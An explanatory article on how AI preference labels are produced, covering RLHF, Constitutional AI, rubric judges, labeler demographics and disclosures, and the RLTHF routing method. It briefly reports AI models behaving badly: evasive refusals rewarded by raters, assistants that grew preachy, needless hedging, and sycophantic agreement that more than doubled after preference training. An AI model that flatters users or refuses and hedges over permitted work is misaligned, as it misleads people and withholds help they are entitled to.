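# The people who still label values for AI models

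## How AI took over most preference labeling and which jobs people kept

Preference labeling is the work of comparing answers from an AI language model and recording which one is better. Companies use the records to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They call the people who do this work annotators, labelers, raters, tutors or trainers.

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. It can then continue almost any passage in the same vein, even an abusive or false one, so developers use preference labels to push it toward some kinds of answer and away from others. These labels settle questions of value, such as how blunt a chatbot is with a frightened patient, how readily it refuses requests, and whether it flatters users. Around the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, people did most of this labeling. AI models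 now do a large part of it, and in some published training recipes they do all of it.

### From a choice to a change in behavior

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026) breaks it into four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. First, annotators rank possible answers by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several annotators ranked the same answers, the designers combine their rankings, for instance by majority. They then use the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that can score any answer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

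Suppose a user asks whether to stop taking a prescribed drug. Answer A explains the risk of stopping suddenly and suggests calling the doctor; answer B says to go ahead. An annotator picks A. The reward model has to turn many thousands of such choices into scores, and the usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

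Here r is the score. If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5, the gap is 1.5, and the formula predicts that an annotator will prefer A about 82 percent of the time. In training, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the annotator's recorded choice, which is 0.20 for A and 1.70 for B. Each label adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty. Only the gap between scores affects the prediction, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same one.

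Much of the detail behind a judgment is lost when it becomes that one number. Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, lists what a single score compresses: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the annotator's culture and the interface the annotator used. Some companies let annotators mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but most training reduces the mark to "chosen" and "rejected". Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* points out that both answers may be wrong, in which case the label still records which was less wrong.

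After that, the annotators are no longer involved. The reward model extends the pattern in their labels, well or badly, to score answers to questions that no annotator ever read. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs the same labels but skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the chosen and rejected answers.

Nothing in this machinery requires that a person make the choice.

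### Constitutional AI

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was the first to publish work that replaced human labels with AI ones on a large scale. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. Crowdworkers still judged which answers were more helpful.

The first stage started from a model trained only to be helpful. The researchers gave it a prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi. They told it to criticize its answer using a written principle and then rewrite the answer to address the criticism. They did this four times per prompt, each time drawing a principle at random from a list of 16, and trained a new model on the rewrites.

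In the second stage, the researchers used a "feedback model" to produce the preference labels. It received a conversation, two answers marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 principles for choosing between them. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the probability the model assigned to each letter as the label, so 70 percent for (A) counted as 0.7 instead of 1. When they let the model reason in writing first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. They limited these to between 40 and 60 percent, because otherwise the trained assistant drifted toward extreme answers. The rest of the procedure was ordinary RLHF. Bai and colleagues called this variant reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

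The reward model in this experiment was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. AI therefore supplied about 57 percent of the labels as early as 2022. Crowdworkers who tested the finished assistants rated those trained on AI harm labels less harmful than those trained on human harm labels.

That result is a less clean comparison of human and AI labels than it seems. The older human labels came from workers whom Anthropic had asked to pick the less harmful answer, and those workers had rewarded evasive refusals. By the final test, Anthropic was telling testers to prefer answers that engaged with the question and explained any objection. The human labels predated that change, but Anthropic could rewrite the principles behind the AI labels in an afternoon and run the labeling again. Bai and colleagues said one of their motives for using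 AI feedback was to avoid collecting new human labels whenever the objective changed.

Assistants trained too long with this method became preachy and added stock reassurances, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to their answers to hostile prompts.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" used a lot of human work, although its method is known for removing such work. People wrote 42,496 harmful prompts and 135,296 helpfulness prompts, and a language model generated about 1.1 million more across both kinds. People also labeled the helpfulness comparisons and made another 18,409 comparisons to test the results.

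### Judges with a checklist

An AI judge is a language model that compares or grades answers in place of a person. A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the judge more room for interpretation than a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for grading an answer, often specific to one prompt. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert gives the example of a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric has hard rules (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period) and softer principles (language that stimulates curiosity). The judge checks the criteria one at a time, and the training software turns the results into a score.

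Rubric criteria can have different weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2025) sorts its criteria into essential, important and optional items, plus "pitfalls" for common mistakes. If an essential item is worth 5 points, an important one 3 and an optional one 1, an answer that meets the first two and misses the third earns 8 of 9 points, or 0.89. That number can then be used as the reward, much like a reward model's score. This makes reinforcement learning possible in areas such as medical advice or science writing, where no program can check whether an answer is correct.

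A person who writes a criterion affects more of a model's training than one who labels a pair of answers, because an AI judge applies the criterion to every answer the model tries. In *Autorubric* (2026), researchers trained a model on 402 prompts, with an average of about 7.4 expert-curated criteria each. AI judging cost about $12 for 50 training steps. The average rubric score on prompts held out from training rose from 0.756 to 0.795.

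However, AI is also taking over rubric writing. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model draft the criteria from the question and a reference answer. In *Rubricon* (2026), researchers had AI refine its own rubrics over two rounds. They used these rubrics to train a model on 1,204 prompts from HealthBench, a test of health conversations, then graded the model on 500 other prompts using rubrics that experts had written. In this design, experts help evaluate the model but no longer help train it.

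### How much of the labeling AI does

The most detailed public evidence comes from open models whose makers publish their data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. The institute assembled preference pairs on 259,922 prompts for the chat version, and its account of how it made the pairs mentions no human labels.

For just over half of the pairs in the dataset, neither a person nor a machine compared the two answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the breakdown. A GPT model judged about 125,000 pairs. For another 125,000, the institute used a rule of thumb, counting the answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, as better and the answer from a model about fifty times smaller as worse. The last 10,000 pairs came from artificial conversations of several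 turns, and the institute also labeled these by which model had written the answer.

The choice between these methods affected how sycophantic the model became. In the same study, the smaller Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after preference training. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophancy than training on the rule-of-thumb pairs alone. The increase was an unintended effect of a labeling method that the developers had chosen to improve scores in mathematics and code.

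NVIDIA, the chipmaker, has instead kept using human preference labels to train its open Nemotron models. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), it trained a reward model on 82,000 preference pairs. About 50,000 of them, or roughly 60 percent, came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections labeled by human annotators. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained the reward model on HelpSteer3, votes by users of the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) kept that mixture. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) still relied primarily on RLHF for chat training and added newly collected preference data.

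These recipes also show that the AI share of labels can fairly be counted in different ways, with very different results. In Nemotron-Cascade 2, the reward model is itself a large language model that compares every pair of answers the chatbot generates for a prompt. Eight answers make 28 comparisons for each prompt, throughout training. AI therefore makes nearly all the judgments, but people still supply a large part of the labels from which the reward model learned its preferences.

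Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which make the best-known chatbots, do not say what share of the preference labels behind their current models came from AI. Lambert, who has bought human data and helped to build open models, writes in the textbook that the balance in the latest systems "is unknown". He says in his lectures that AI feedback "became the default", but also that leading laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. There is therefore documentation that AI now makes most preference judgments for some open models, while for closed models this is a likely inference from practice elsewhere and from price.

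Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more, while an AI label costs less than one cent. At those rates, the 125,000 GPT-judged pairs in Olmo 3 would have cost under $1,250 to label with AI and between $125,000 and $1.25 million to label with people. Human labels also come with contracts. Lambert describes a small one as worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and expects the buyer to throw out much of the early material. Many teams new to RLHF skip human data because of the cost, whatever they think of its quality.

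Lambert passes on the rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Noise tends to average out over many labels, but a shared bias ends up in the model. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that AI judges weighed long, referenced answers quite differently from people, and in some data responded to surface features such as the length of the answer or the year of a cited work. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns where advertisements may appear in a chatbot's answer, a small model was the weakest judge in the comparison until it was trained on human choices. It then clearly outperformed much larger models that had only received instructions. At least in this niche, human labels captured preferences that a strong general model did not reproduce.

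### Who writes the rules

As AI took over the routine comparisons, people moved to the start and end of the process. *Synthetic Data*, Manning's summary of a chapter by Lambert, describes their role as setting objectives, making benchmarks and handling the hardest problems. In practice, they do about six jobs: writing the company's rule document, writing rubrics, labeling the cases that software passes to them, checking AI judges, testing models before release, and giving feedback as ordinary users.

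A few people can have the most influence through the rule document. In the 2022 experiment, 16 labeling principles governed 182,831 comparisons, or about 11,400 each. Bai and colleagues said they wrote the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop such principles in the future.

Anthropic has since replaced the list with a long essay on how Claude should behave and why. The January 2026 version credits Amanda Askell as its main author and Joe Carlsmith, Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky among the other contributors. The company also asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments. Askell, Olah and Kaplan had all co-written the 2022 paper, so the group of authors has been fairly stable. OpenAI published its counterpart, the Model Spec, in 2024 under the company's name. Both companies have at times asked members of the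 public about their rules, but employees wrote them.

The people who write the rules seem to shape a chatbot's values more than any single annotator does, since each annotator handles only a small part of the data. But their influence may be limited. Bai and colleagues found that the number of principles made no significant difference to how harmless the rewritten answers were, which suggests that the results depended largely on what the model already associated with the word "harmful". Rules also act only through the data made from them, and Lambert calls the path from written specification to data to behavior largely unaudited. Outsiders can read the Model Spec, but they cannot check how far the labels, human or AI, followed it. Some recipes label pairs by the size of the model that wrote each answer, as in half of Olmo 3's data, so no rule document affects those labels.

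### Checking the judge

Some items still go to people because an AI judge is likely to get them wrong. Lambert reads the recent research as favoring this split, with people labeling the hard items and AI labeling the bulk. An item may be hard because the judge is likely to err even though people would agree on the answer, or because people disagree among themselves. More skilled annotators help only with the first problem.

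To tell the two apart, researchers measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often annotators give the same label. The raw percentage misleads, because two people who guess will agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two annotators each compare the same 100 pairs of answers:

| | Second annotator picks A | Second annotator picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator picks A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
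| First annotator picks B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 30 = 75 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.75. The first picks A 60 percent of the time and the second 55 percent. If their choices were unrelated, both would pick A on 0.60 × 0.55 = 33 percent of pairs and both would pick B on 0.40 × 0.45 = 18 percent, for a chance agreement of 0.51. Kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the most there could be:

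kappa = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one label is rare. If two annotators each mark 5 of 100 answers as harmful but pick entirely different ones, they still agree on 90 percent of the answers, while kappa is slightly below zero.

Annotators can do good work and still have a low kappa. Coyne argues that agreement is a sensible test when annotators are looking for one correct answer, such as a fact or the company's policy. When they are there to represent the range of views in a population, there is no reason to expect them to agree, and a designer who removes the dissenters loses some of the views the project was meant to collect.

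The same comparison can be made between people and AI judges, though often with very few people. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, had four annotators check 100 pairs that three AI judges had labeled. When the judges were unanimous, their label matched the human consensus 77.4 percent of the time. When they split two to one, the match fell to 57.9 percent, not far above chance. The annotators also agreed less with one another on the split pairs. The researchers discarded those pairs instead of having people relabel them, which cost less but meant the model learned nothing from them.

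Other checks are similar. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) recruited four annotators on campus. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used three non-experts from inside the organization and collected no demographic information. Groups this small are reasonable for a quick test of a method, but they mean that an AI judge can be checked against the preferences of just three colleagues.

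*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) used only a random tenth of the human votes in a set from Chatbot Arena to correct an AI judge's labels on the rest. Suppose the sample shows that the judge picks model X in 90 percent of the cases where people prefer X, and in 30 percent of the cases where they do not. If the judge then declares X the winner in 60 percent of all comparisons, the corrected figure is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 50 percent, which means X has no lead. One matchup had 493 votes, so about 49 human votes corrected the judge's labels on the other 444.

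### Last tests and everyday users

People still try out a model before its release. The Allen Institute's staff put each candidate version of *Olmo 3* through what they call "vibe tests", in which they read its answers to sets of questions and judge them by impression. A version trained to give shorter answers scored worse on several benchmarks, especially in mathematics, but the staff kept it because they almost uniformly preferred it in the vibe tests. The model's preference data contains no human labels, but the preferences of this small and unrepresentative group still decided in favor of shorter answers, a difference users notice at once.

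Users are the largest group and the least aware of their role. ChatGPT has at times shown people two answers side by side and asked which they prefer, and many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Lambert notes that some products use these clicks to train the next model, while others use them only to measure the current one. The person clicking usually cannot tell which. On Chatbot Arena, visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models. NVIDIA trained the Nemotron reward model on a commercially usable part of a set of 140,000 such votes, so these visitors served as annotators although no one had hired, instructed or paid them.

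## OpenAI's labelers of 2022 and what laboratories disclose about theirs now

In March 2022, eight months before it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI published an unusually full account of its annotators. They had helped train InstructGPT, a version of the GPT-3 language model that follows instructions instead of just continuing a text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) explained how OpenAI chose these people, reported a survey of who they were, and thanked them by name in the acknowledgments.

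### Forty contractors and a four-part test

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. The contractors wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate, ranked answers that models had produced, and judged the finished models. Each ranking covered four to nine answers to one prompt, and a ranking of nine yielded 36 pairwise comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had only one labeler judge most comparisons.

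Some of the prompts were political, sexual or violent. OpenAI wanted people who would notice harmful content and who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, so it gave candidates a test in four parts:

1. Candidates marked which prompts and answers were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings. The researchers had marked the same material and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
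2. Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt by overall quality. The researchers compared these rankings with their own.
3. Candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts that called for some nuance, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for roughly 75 percent agreement on the first two parts and an average score of 6 on the third. These were soft cutoffs, and the final choice was subjective, though based on anonymized results. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group but wanted a team that could together recognize offense against many kinds of people, so the fourth part asked candidates what they felt able to judge.

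The candidates who passed the test agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without testing them, and kept their labels out of the training data. This group agreed more often, 77.3 percent of the time. The difference makes it hard to argue that the test produced a uniform team, but it doesn't prove that the test selected for disagreement, because the two groups may have judged different material.

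The second group tested whether people who had not helped train InstructGPT would also like its answers. They preferred it to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. In another check, the researchers divided the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four of them and predicted the choices of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for labelers whose data the models had seen. Two labelers agreed with each other only slightly more often. But everyone in these checks came through the same two vendors, so the results are weak evidence of how well the preferences would suit anyone else.

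The preferences came partly from OpenAI's researchers, who wrote the labelers' instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. They told the labelers to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, then had the same labelers put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They also told them to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and suspected that this was part of the reason InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length on simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to their own preferences as well as the labelers', and did not claim that either group was the right source.

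### Nineteen replies

Nineteen people, a little under half of the team, answered the voluntary, anonymous demographic survey. The published nationality percentages fit 18 replies: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35. Seventeen had at least an undergraduate degree, including seven with a master's, and nobody had a doctorate.

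So few labelers replied that each one accounts for about five percentage points. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, also misreports the figures. It says 53 percent of the labelers were based in Southeast Asia and 17 percent in the United States, but the 53 percent is the share who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, and the 17 percent is the share with American nationality. The only Southeast Asian nationality in the results is Filipino, at 22 percent. The published list of ethnicities has no entry for South Asians, so the Bangladeshis probably chose Southeast Asian.

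Seventeen of the same 19 people agreed that the pay was fair, and all 19 were glad to have done the work. OpenAI's appendix on the labelers does not give the wage. The survey was voluntary, and contented workers may have been more willing to fill it in for their client.

The 21 labelers OpenAI surveyed for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) were more likely to be White and American than the 2022 labelers. If the workforce could change that much between two projects, the 2022 survey is weak evidence about who labels for OpenAI today.

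### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic took a looser approach in the same year. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described the human labeling that came before the company's Constitutional AI experiment. Workers chatted with a model and chose between two possible answers at each turn. They worked mainly through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

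Anthropic opened the job to workers in the United States who held the site's "Masters" qualification. It soon found that roughly 20 people were producing about 80 percent of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations for sophistication and variety, and put the workers they liked on a "select" list. Adding freelancers from Upwork brought the list to about 30. The researchers had guessed that people who write well and raise interesting subjects would also judge answers well. They did not screen anyone for agreement, and largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

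When the researchers later labeled about 320 of the same comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Yet the largest reward model trained on the workers' choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, probably because random mistakes average out. Some errors were too common to average out. Workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work, even though Anthropic had told them that lying is not helpful.

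Bai and colleagues surveyed both the select workers and a larger general pool, who worked less regularly and mostly tried to provoke harmful answers. The table compares them with OpenAI's respondents.

| | OpenAI labelers | Anthropic select workers | Anthropic general workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 19 | 28 | 115 |
| Where they came from | At least ten countries | Mostly or all US | US |
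| Women | 44% | 46% | 52% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| College degree or higher | 89% | 71% | 64% |
| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |

The two laboratories were training similar assistants, a few weeks apart, on the preferences of very different people. Neither had planned the mix of people it recruited. Anthropic had tried Mechanical Turk workers from other countries and judged their work worse, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. Because of that judgment, its data excluded people from most countries.

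Tables like this count each person once, however many labels that person contributed to training. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), another Anthropic study, involved 324 US crowdworkers who tried to make models misbehave. About 50 of them produced some 80 percent of the attacks, averaging roughly twenty times as many per person as the rest. The study's demographic figures cover the whole group, so they could be accurate and still misdescribe the people who produced most of the data. The paper also disclosed pay, which was $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations on Mechanical Turk, or at least $15 to $19 an hour, and $20 an hour on Upwork.

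### What a test of agreement selects for

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of research on RLHF, describes a method like OpenAI's, in which developers measure how often labelers agree with experts and keep only those who agree often. As Coyne's argument implies, this suits questions with a correct answer. On questions of value, an applicant can lose points either for being careless or for holding different values from the experts.

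Suppose a test has 100 comparisons. On 60 of them nearly everyone would accept the same answer, and the other 40 turn on values. Three people apply:

| Applicant | Matches on 60 clear items | Matches on 40 contested items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, shares the researchers' outlook | 57 | 32 | 89% |
| Careful, has a different outlook | 57 | 14 | 71% |
| Careless, shares the researchers' outlook | 48 | 28 | 76% |

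A strict cutoff of 75 percent would admit the careless applicant and reject a careful one. Applying it to a whole pool of candidates moves the team's average opinion toward that of the company's staff. If labelers and researchers later agree about a contested answer, their agreement is weaker independent support for the company's view, because the company has already turned away many of the people who would have disagreed.

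How far this happened at OpenAI is unclear, because the company did not publish who failed the test or how they answered. The soft cutoffs and the question about cultural groups both worked against the narrowing. A 75 percent cutoff also allows labelers to differ widely. If two labelers each disagree with the researchers on a different quarter of two-way choices, they will disagree with each other half the time.

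Anthropic ran into a related problem when it had crowdworkers review one another's conversations. Workers who often raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores because the choice between two answers was harder. A company that dismissed people for low agreement could lose the workers who did its most demanding work. Choosing people for their writing avoids that problem but favors educated, fluent speakers of English. At Anthropic, most of that skew already existed in the general pool, where 64 percent of workers had a degree, compared with about a third of the US population.

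### What the companies publish now

Google also published such a survey for LaMDA, an early chatbot model. *LaMDA* (2022) includes demographic tables for its raters, among them 116 people who labeled answers for safety, and acknowledges that the crowdworkers may not reflect the model's users. But *Decoding Alignment* found no further information about OpenAI's annotators for GPT-4 or later work.

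OpenAI's disclosures are very general. In the 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, a safety document released with the models, OpenAI lists information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among its training data. Its summary of GPT-5.2's training content, published under the European Union's AI Act, mentions "human-generated text". Neither phrase shows whether the people ranked answers, wrote them or did both.

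Anthropic is more specific about the work. Its system card for Claude 4, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, says that workers on data platforms help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". So people were still choosing between answers for Claude in 2025. Anthropic also says it works only with platforms committed to fair pay and safe workplaces. Its standard contract requires vendors to meet minimum expectations for workers' wellbeing, but only to "consider" its best practices.

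Anthropic has repeated the statement across several models. *Anthropic*, a page of outside notes, records it in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. ConductAtlas' *Crowd Worker Welfare and Procurement Standards*, a machine-written summary, reports it in the card for Claude Opus 4.8 and notes that the duties fall on the contracted platforms. The statement describes what Anthropic expects of its vendors, but doesn't disclose whether they comply or what hourly pay counts as "fair".

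Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile the broadest check on such disclosures, an annual index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items. Three items concern human data work: who supplies newly created data, what instructions the workers receive, and how the company treats them. To earn the third point, a company must either disclose the workers' pay, their protections, and any country where at least a quarter of them live, or state that it does not know.

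OpenAI scored zero on instructions and on treatment, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, although it had prepared its own submission. Anthropic scored zero on all three items. It told the researchers that it used internal teams and various outside vendors, and that further details were proprietary. The researchers acknowledged that Anthropic had described protections in some detail, but it had left out pay. They also declined to count the instructions Anthropic had published in 2022, because outsiders could not tell whether they were still in use.

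The index groups these three items with nine others on how companies obtain data, such as web crawling and licensing. The group's scores are therefore only a rough guide to openness about labor, but they contrast sharply with the scores for disclosing how a model is supposed to behave:

| Company and model | Obtaining data | Model behavior |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 75% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 100% |
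| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 75% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 75% |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% |

The best-known laboratories are fairly open about their rules but much less open about where their data comes from, including who applies those rules. IBM earned every point in both columns, so disclosure is possible, though IBM sells mainly to businesses that may ask for it. Competition is a plausible reason to keep instructions and vendors secret, but a weaker one for withholding labelers' hourly wages or countries of residence, both of which Anthropic published in 2022.

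The index covers models that the companies have since replaced, and practices may have changed. Wan and colleagues also note that several companies in the 2024 edition reported using no human labor to create training data, so some developers may have no hidden workforce. But an outsider cannot work out from these documents how many people labeled data for o3 and Claude 4, where they lived, what they earned or how they got the job. Nor can an outsider tell whether OpenAI still tests candidates for agreement with its researchers, or whether a couple of dozen people still produce most of Anthropic's human labels.

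## Systems that send only the hard cases to people

A company that wants to buy fewer human labels can use routing. An AI judge labels every pair of answers, software estimates which labels are probably wrong, and annotators see only those pairs. Routing makes human judgment cheaper, and it also changes which questions people answer and how much each answer counts.

One well-documented method is RLTHF, short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (*RLTHF*, 2025) developed it, mainly at Microsoft, for businesses that pay an outside firm to adapt a chatbot to their needs. Often only the business's own specialists may read all of the data. Their time is expensive, and the outside firm cannot perfect its instructions to an AI judge by studying examples it isn't allowed to see.

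### How RLTHF finds the AI's likely mistakes

The process begins with an ordinary AI judge. GPT-4o receives a description of the task, a list of criteria such as helpfulness and honesty, and two answers, and picks one. It does this for every pair. The researchers train a reward model on these choices and then use it to score the same pairs again. For each pair they calculate:

reward gap = score of the answer GPT-4o chose − score of the answer it rejected

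The gap shows how well one of GPT-4o's choices fits the pattern of its others. Suppose GPT-4o usually prefers direct answers. The reward model learns to score directness highly, so a pair in which GPT-4o chose the direct answer might have a gap of 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. If GPT-4o chose an evasive answer in another pair, the gap might be −1.2, because the reward model scores the rejected answer higher. A gap near zero means the two answers differ little in the qualities that usually determine GPT-4o's choices.

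When the researchers sort the pairs from the largest gap to the smallest, they get a curve with two sharp bends, which they call the elbow and the knee. In real use nobody knows which labels are right, so the bends serve as rough borders:

| Part of the sorted list | Reward gap | What happens to the AI's label |
|---|---|---|
| Above the elbow | Large and positive | The software keeps it |
| Between elbow and knee | Smaller | The software keeps some and sets others aside |
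| Below the knee | Around zero or negative | People label a batch of these pairs |
| The very bottom | Strongly negative | The software reverses it without asking anyone |

The bottom group starts at a gap as far below zero as the elbow is above it. For example, if the elbow is at +1, the software reverses every label with a gap below −1, and people start with the pairs at that border. Users also check a sample from the top of the list, less than 0.1 percent of the data, to make sure the judge has broadly understood the task.

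The researchers then train a new reward model on the improved labels, sort the pairs again and send people another batch. One of the two settings that control what goes into each new training set is the back-off ratio, which determines how far above the knee a pair must be for the software to accept its AI label. A high ratio excludes more of the doubtful pairs in the middle, which makes the labels cleaner but the examples less varied. Xu and colleagues set it at 60 percent for the first three rounds and lowered it to 10 percent by the sixth. Pairs that the software sets aside go back into the list for the next sorting.

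The amplification ratio is the number of times each human-labeled pair appears in the training set. The standard setting is four copies, so that the AI labels don't outweigh a small batch of human corrections. Using one copy or eight worked less well, because one had too little effect in the early rounds and eight risked overfitting the model to the few pairs that people had labeled.

To concentrate the human work further, the researchers ran the cycle on a random quarter of the data, with people labeling 4 percent of that quarter in each round. They then used the last reward model to relabel the full dataset and trained a chatbot on the result, so the annotators' choices influenced the chatbot only through what the reward model had learned from them.

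### Accuracy with 6 percent human labels

Xu and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets. HH-RLHF holds about 161,000 comparisons from the crowdworkers who helped train Anthropic's early assistant. TL;DR, from OpenAI's summarization project, holds about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit post summaries. Accuracy here means the share of unseen pairs on which the model picked the answer people had preferred.

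On HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7 percent with GPT-4o alone to 89.6 percent when people labeled 6 percent of the dataset. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8 to 88.0 percent when people labeled 7 percent. With 6 percent human labels, labeling targeted pairs raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as labeling the same number of random pairs on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR.

The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones it needed. These are the accuracies after five rounds:

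| Version | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, AI labels only | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Five rounds without human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, but no repetition or back-off | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Without human labels, the reward model could not improve much on the AI judge whose labels it was trained on. But human labels had almost no effect when each counted once among all the doubtful AI labels. They became effective only when the software repeated them and removed some of those AI labels.

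### The people in the experiment

When the method required a human judgment, the software looked up a choice already recorded in the dataset, so nobody labeled anything for these tests.

Xu and colleagues had already reversed many of those choices. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those that didn't match its predictions, 25 percent in HH-RLHF and 20 percent in TL;DR. They then used the altered labels as the correct human answers in every experiment. This was sensible because both datasets contain many careless labels, which RLTHF would have sorted among the hard cases and copied four times.

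Still, the alteration makes the 89.6 percent hard to interpret. The reward model that did the cleaning was trained on every original label in HH-RLHF but matched only 75 percent of them. A score near 90 percent therefore measures agreement with human preferences that another reward model had already made more consistent. Some of the reversed labels were surely mistakes, but others may have been considered choices by people with unusual preferences, and the procedure cannot separate the two. It reversed about 40,000 labels in HH-RLHF, roughly four times the 9,700 or so that RLTHF then used as human input.

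The same caution applies to the claim that RLTHF does better than full human labeling. Xu and colleagues trained small chatbots on each set of labels and measured how often their answers beat those of a common baseline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model, picked the winners:

| Labels used for HH-RLHF | Win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% |
| Human labels after the reversals | 55.7% |
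| RLTHF | 58.1% |

By this measure, the original crowdworkers' labels were barely better than GPT-4o's. That may reflect poor human work, or one AI model's bias toward labels that other models have tidied up. Only a test with human judges could show which. The labor saving was also simulated, since the researchers needed all the human labels to produce the answer key.

Unlike a recorded label, a live annotator can also be swayed by what the AI chose. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers tag quotations from community discussions with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some saw tags suggested by an AI model, and they adopted the suggestions so often that the overall pattern of labels changed. They were no faster than the workers without suggestions, though they mostly felt more confident. The AI scored higher when the researchers graded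 it against labels it had influenced. If reviewers of hard cases can see the AI's choices, a company that pays for human corrections may get labels that largely repeat those choices.

The reward gap can miss errors too. It finds labels that break the judge's pattern, so an error the judge makes consistently looks like an easy case. If GPT-4o always favored longer answers, the reward model would learn to favor them as well. The pairs would have large gaps and stay at the top of the list, where people check fewer than one in a thousand.

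To find out how good an AI judge is overall, people need to see a sample that resembles the whole dataset. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 random samples and measures how closely the judge agrees with other AI models on each. People then label the sample where that agreement is closest to its level in the full dataset. This method needed 32.5 percent fewer human labels than plain random sampling for the same precision. A company that shows people only hard cases saves more, but it learns little about the cases it leaves to the machine.

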